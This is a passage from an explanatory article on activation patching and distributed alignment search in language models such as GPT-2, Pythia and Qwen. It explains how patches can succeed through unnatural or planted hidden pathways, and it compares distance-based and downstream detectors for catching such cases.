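| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction the search found | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 13.5% |
| The whole activation | 123.6% | −8% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Many directions in this MLP are disconnected from its output, because it has 3,072 internal numbers and only 768 outputs.

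Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the test sentences used new names, places and templates. The search even found an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found patches along a single direction that made the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also show that such patches are closely related to a common method of editing facts by making a small change to one layer's weights. This could explain why these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

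### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. Several of them developed distributed alignment search, and they regard the effects as facts about how networks arrange information. The tiny network's output can also be written like this:

y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃.

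On ordinary inputs this is x − x + x. On this reading, h₁ + h₂ represents x, but another term cancels its effect. The patch changes only one of these two terms, so the result is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between good and bad directions is artificial in this network.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. They apply it to h₃, the direction everyone accepts, and find that only 20% of the effect survives, with an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this figure depends on a detail. The vector left after the removal, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than 1, and they patch along it without rescaling it. With rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues' own code includes, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

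Their broader complaint still holds, because the suspicious direction also passes the rescaled test. The tiny network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part makes both directions the same. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, and the test can distinguish directions there.

Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They see this as a failure to find anything. They add that a patch can remove half of a preference without mattering, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 initially favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Three components with effects this large would be enough to change the answer.

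Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the search could succeed by finding a direction that inserts one particular answer.

Wu and colleagues' searches support Makelov and colleagues' claim that the MLP contains hardly any information about name order, as does the evidence from whole-layer patching and random weights. This is consistent with the weaker claim, which is plainly true, that the direction can influence GPT-2's output. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every component's output at that position passes through it. They also recommend checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

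### Mixing two natural states

The tiny network's natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), so no input produces the state (3, 2, 1). In the circle example from Grant and colleagues, mixing the coordinates of two natural states also produced an unnatural state, which lay outside the circle at √2 times its radius from the centre.

The proof for other shapes starts from the assumption that no patch leaves the natural region. A researcher could then replace a state's coordinates one at a time with values from other natural states, and every result would still be natural. The region would therefore contain every combination of the coordinate values found in natural states. Among regions without holes or dents, only a box whose sides line up with the axes has this property.

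Grant and colleagues also tested three methods used on language models. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), extends distributed alignment search to learn how many dimensions a variable needs. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

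### A decision that flips for the wrong reason

They show what can go wrong with a small network whose state has four numbers, (a, b, c, d). Three units process the state, and each outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5);
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5);
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d).

The score is the sum of the three units. The network assigns the input to class A if the score is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). To turn a B into an A, the researcher adds the difference between these averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

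| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Case 1, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Case 2, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
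| Midpoint of the A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

The patch succeeds in both cases. In case 1, the new decision comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. The patch therefore works through a hidden pathway, and its success gives no evidence about how the network normally recognises an A.

In case 2, the decision comes from unit 1, which exceeds its threshold only because d is 0.5, adding 0.25 to its sum. In every natural A state d is 0, so the patch works only because of a remnant of class B. A list of active units would not reveal this, because unit 1 is also active for the natural state (1, 0, 1, 0).

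To repair the patch, Grant and colleagues move each patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. In both cases that point is the midpoint, where the score is 0 and the decision no longer flips. They take this to confirm that the patch worked only by leaving the natural region. But the network doesn't classify the midpoint as A, even though the states on either side are A states, so any patch that ended there would fail, however well it captured the natural mechanism. Every other point on the line between the two states activates unit 1 or unit 2, so the midpoint is the only one the network doesn't classify as A. No natural input produces the midpoint either, so a state can lie between natural states without being natural.

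### Harmless changes and dormant ones

An unnatural patched state can be harmless. Suppose a state contains two numbers that usually rise and fall together, and later layers use only the sign of the second. Natural states might include (1, 1) and (4, 4), while a patch produces (4, 1). This pair never occurs naturally, but its second number is still positive, so the model behaves as before. The patch is harmless if the claim is about which features control the output. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for deciding whether a change does harm.

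Some changes look harmless only because the researcher hasn't tried the right context. Grant and colleagues call them dormant. To illustrate, they extend the four-number network with a class C and a number k that comes from the context:

- score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3;
- score for B = 0.25;
- score for C = unit 3 + k − 1.

The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B. On the natural states, C can win only if k is above 1.25. After the patch in case 1, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5. C then wins whenever k is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only with values of k at or below 0.75 would always see A and miss the side effect. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying a range of them and reporting how much the patched states differ from natural ones.

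They also add a penalty to distributed alignment search. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the feature values the patched activation should have. The penalty grows with the distance and angle between the patched activation and this average. In the setting of *Interpretability at Scale*, which uses a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

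In an artificial task with ten classes, searching for directions with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of the search. Across 30 searches, larger distances were associated with worse transfer to new classes. However, these searches used three different training objectives, so the choice of objective could have affected both distance and transfer.

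Averaging can cause the same problem here as in the repair. In the four-number network, the average of the natural A states is the midpoint, so the penalty would pull patches towards a state that the network classifies as B. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

### Planting pathways in language models

In a real language model, nobody knows which successful patches rely on a hidden pathway, so there is no answer key for testing a detector. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen created one by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit computes:

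output = max(0, u · x − b).

Here x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on the test prompts, so only an intervention can activate the unit on those prompts. Rerunning each patch with the planted units switched off shows whether the patch's effect depended on them.

The pathways came in four kinds:

- silent pathways, made of new units that affect the output directly;
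- hijacked pathways, which add input to one existing neuron;
- distributed pathways, which add input to 64 existing neurons;
- in-range pathways, which add input to 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range.

With an in-range pathway, only the combination of values is unusual, much as in case 2. The other three kinds of pathway push individual units outside their natural range.

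Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only while the planted units are on. They then tested whether detectors could distinguish these from genuine successes.

One detector measures the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural activation. A second detector reruns the patched model while forcing each neuron in the later MLPs, at the last token, to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for its answer shrinks a lot, the patch relied on unusual activity. A variant of this detector first moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones.

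The table shows how often a detector scores a success through the wrong mechanism higher than a genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. Each range covers the averages for different models, tasks and kinds of pathway.

| Detector | Silent, hijacked and distributed | In-range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, "he" or "she" | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, "is" or "are" | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
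| Downstream test, both tasks | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Downstream test with natural neighbours, both tasks | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The downstream test's high scores in the first column are weaker evidence than they look, because forcing a silent planted unit into its natural range means setting it to zero, which is almost how Liu and Chen define the right answer. They describe these results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the informative test. On the in-range pathways, the basic version scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. The variant raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most tests, but it was no better than guessing on the pronoun task in Qwen.

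### Why distance is a poor warning

On the pronoun task, distance from natural activations was worse than guessing at distinguishing patches that worked through a planted pathway from genuine successes. This held for every model and every kind of pathway. The planted-pathway patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to change the model's decision through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one.

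The same thing happens in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network. The misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.4 away from the nearest natural state, (2, 0, 2). The correct patch, on h₃, produces (1, 0, 5), which is about 2.8 away from (3, 0, 3). A warning based on distance would therefore rate the correct patch as more suspicious.

Distance was more useful, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84, when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and asked whether a planted pathway had supplied most of the model's preference. Distance can therefore help identify drastic changes, but it helps least with successful interventions, which researchers usually base their conclusions on.

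Software for interpreting models already includes such warnings. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a library for studying reward models, flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. Among the successes in Liu and Chen's tests, this kind of distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82. Adding effect size is unlikely to help much, because a successful patch usually has a large effect whichever pathway it uses. The library would label a genuine success far from natural activations "pernicious" and give no warning about a wrong-mechanism success close to them.

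A procedure by Grant and colleagues isolates the part of a patched activation that lies outside the natural region, adds it to ordinary activations, and checks whether the output changes. Liu and Chen compared this procedure with distance measures in a small artificial network, setting each detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases. The procedure wrongly flagged 4% of harmless changes, compared with 93 to 100% for the distance measures. In the language models, however, its scores among successes ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

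### Searches that find the planted pathways

Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when a model contained silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, 81 to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on them. The search doesn't distinguish between natural and planted pathways, so it tends to find whichever changes the answer more easily.

The results for "is" and "are" varied more. The share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 46 to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47 to 76% in Qwen. All these figures depend on how strong the planted pathways are. Liu and Chen set their strength so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation of natural variation shifts the log-odds between the two answers by about 3. This makes the pathways attractive targets.

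They also ran a search that excluded the direction found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which activations vary most. These directions carry much of the natural signal, so a successful patch would have to rely on other directions. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this search still succeeded in 12 to 26% of cases with these three kinds of pathway, and every success relied mainly on a planted pathway.

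A penalty on unusual activity in later layers worked well for the unrestricted search, though Liu and Chen tried it only on GPT-2. On the pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that relied on unnatural pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Under the restricted search, 92–100% of the remaining successes still used planted pathways. The penalty can steer a search towards the natural mechanism if the search is allowed to find it, but it doesn't make a restricted search trustworthy.

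### Models with nothing planted

The planted pathways show that this can happen but not how often, so Liu and Chen also applied the downstream test to unmodified models. For all of these except Pythia-1.4B, they added the task of choosing between two names. They counted a success as suspicious if keeping later neurons within their natural ranges removed more preference for the answer than the model has on a typical prompt. For standard methods, including whole-activation patches and ordinary distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models were suspicious, and none in Qwen were.

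Even when searches were restricted, their successes were usually not suspicious. In Pythia-6.9B, a search that had to avoid only the earlier direction and one direction of high variation succeeded in 24 to 33% of cases, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The natural signal probably extends beyond the directions the search avoided, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that success in an unexpected place can reflect genuine structure.

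Qwen was the exception, with 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes (about 32%) on the choice between "is" and "are" being suspicious. Excluding four high-variation directions instead of one gave 47 of 155. All of these cases came from patches at the last token in one layer and involved neurons that are active on ordinary text but had moved outside their usual range. The search succeeded in only 6% of attempts, so suspicious successes made up about 2% of all attempts. Liu and Chen call them candidates because later layers may compensate when the test restricts earlier ones, which can make a patch look more dependent on unusual activity than it is.

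The low figures for the other models are evidence only against pathways that push individual neurons outside their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.
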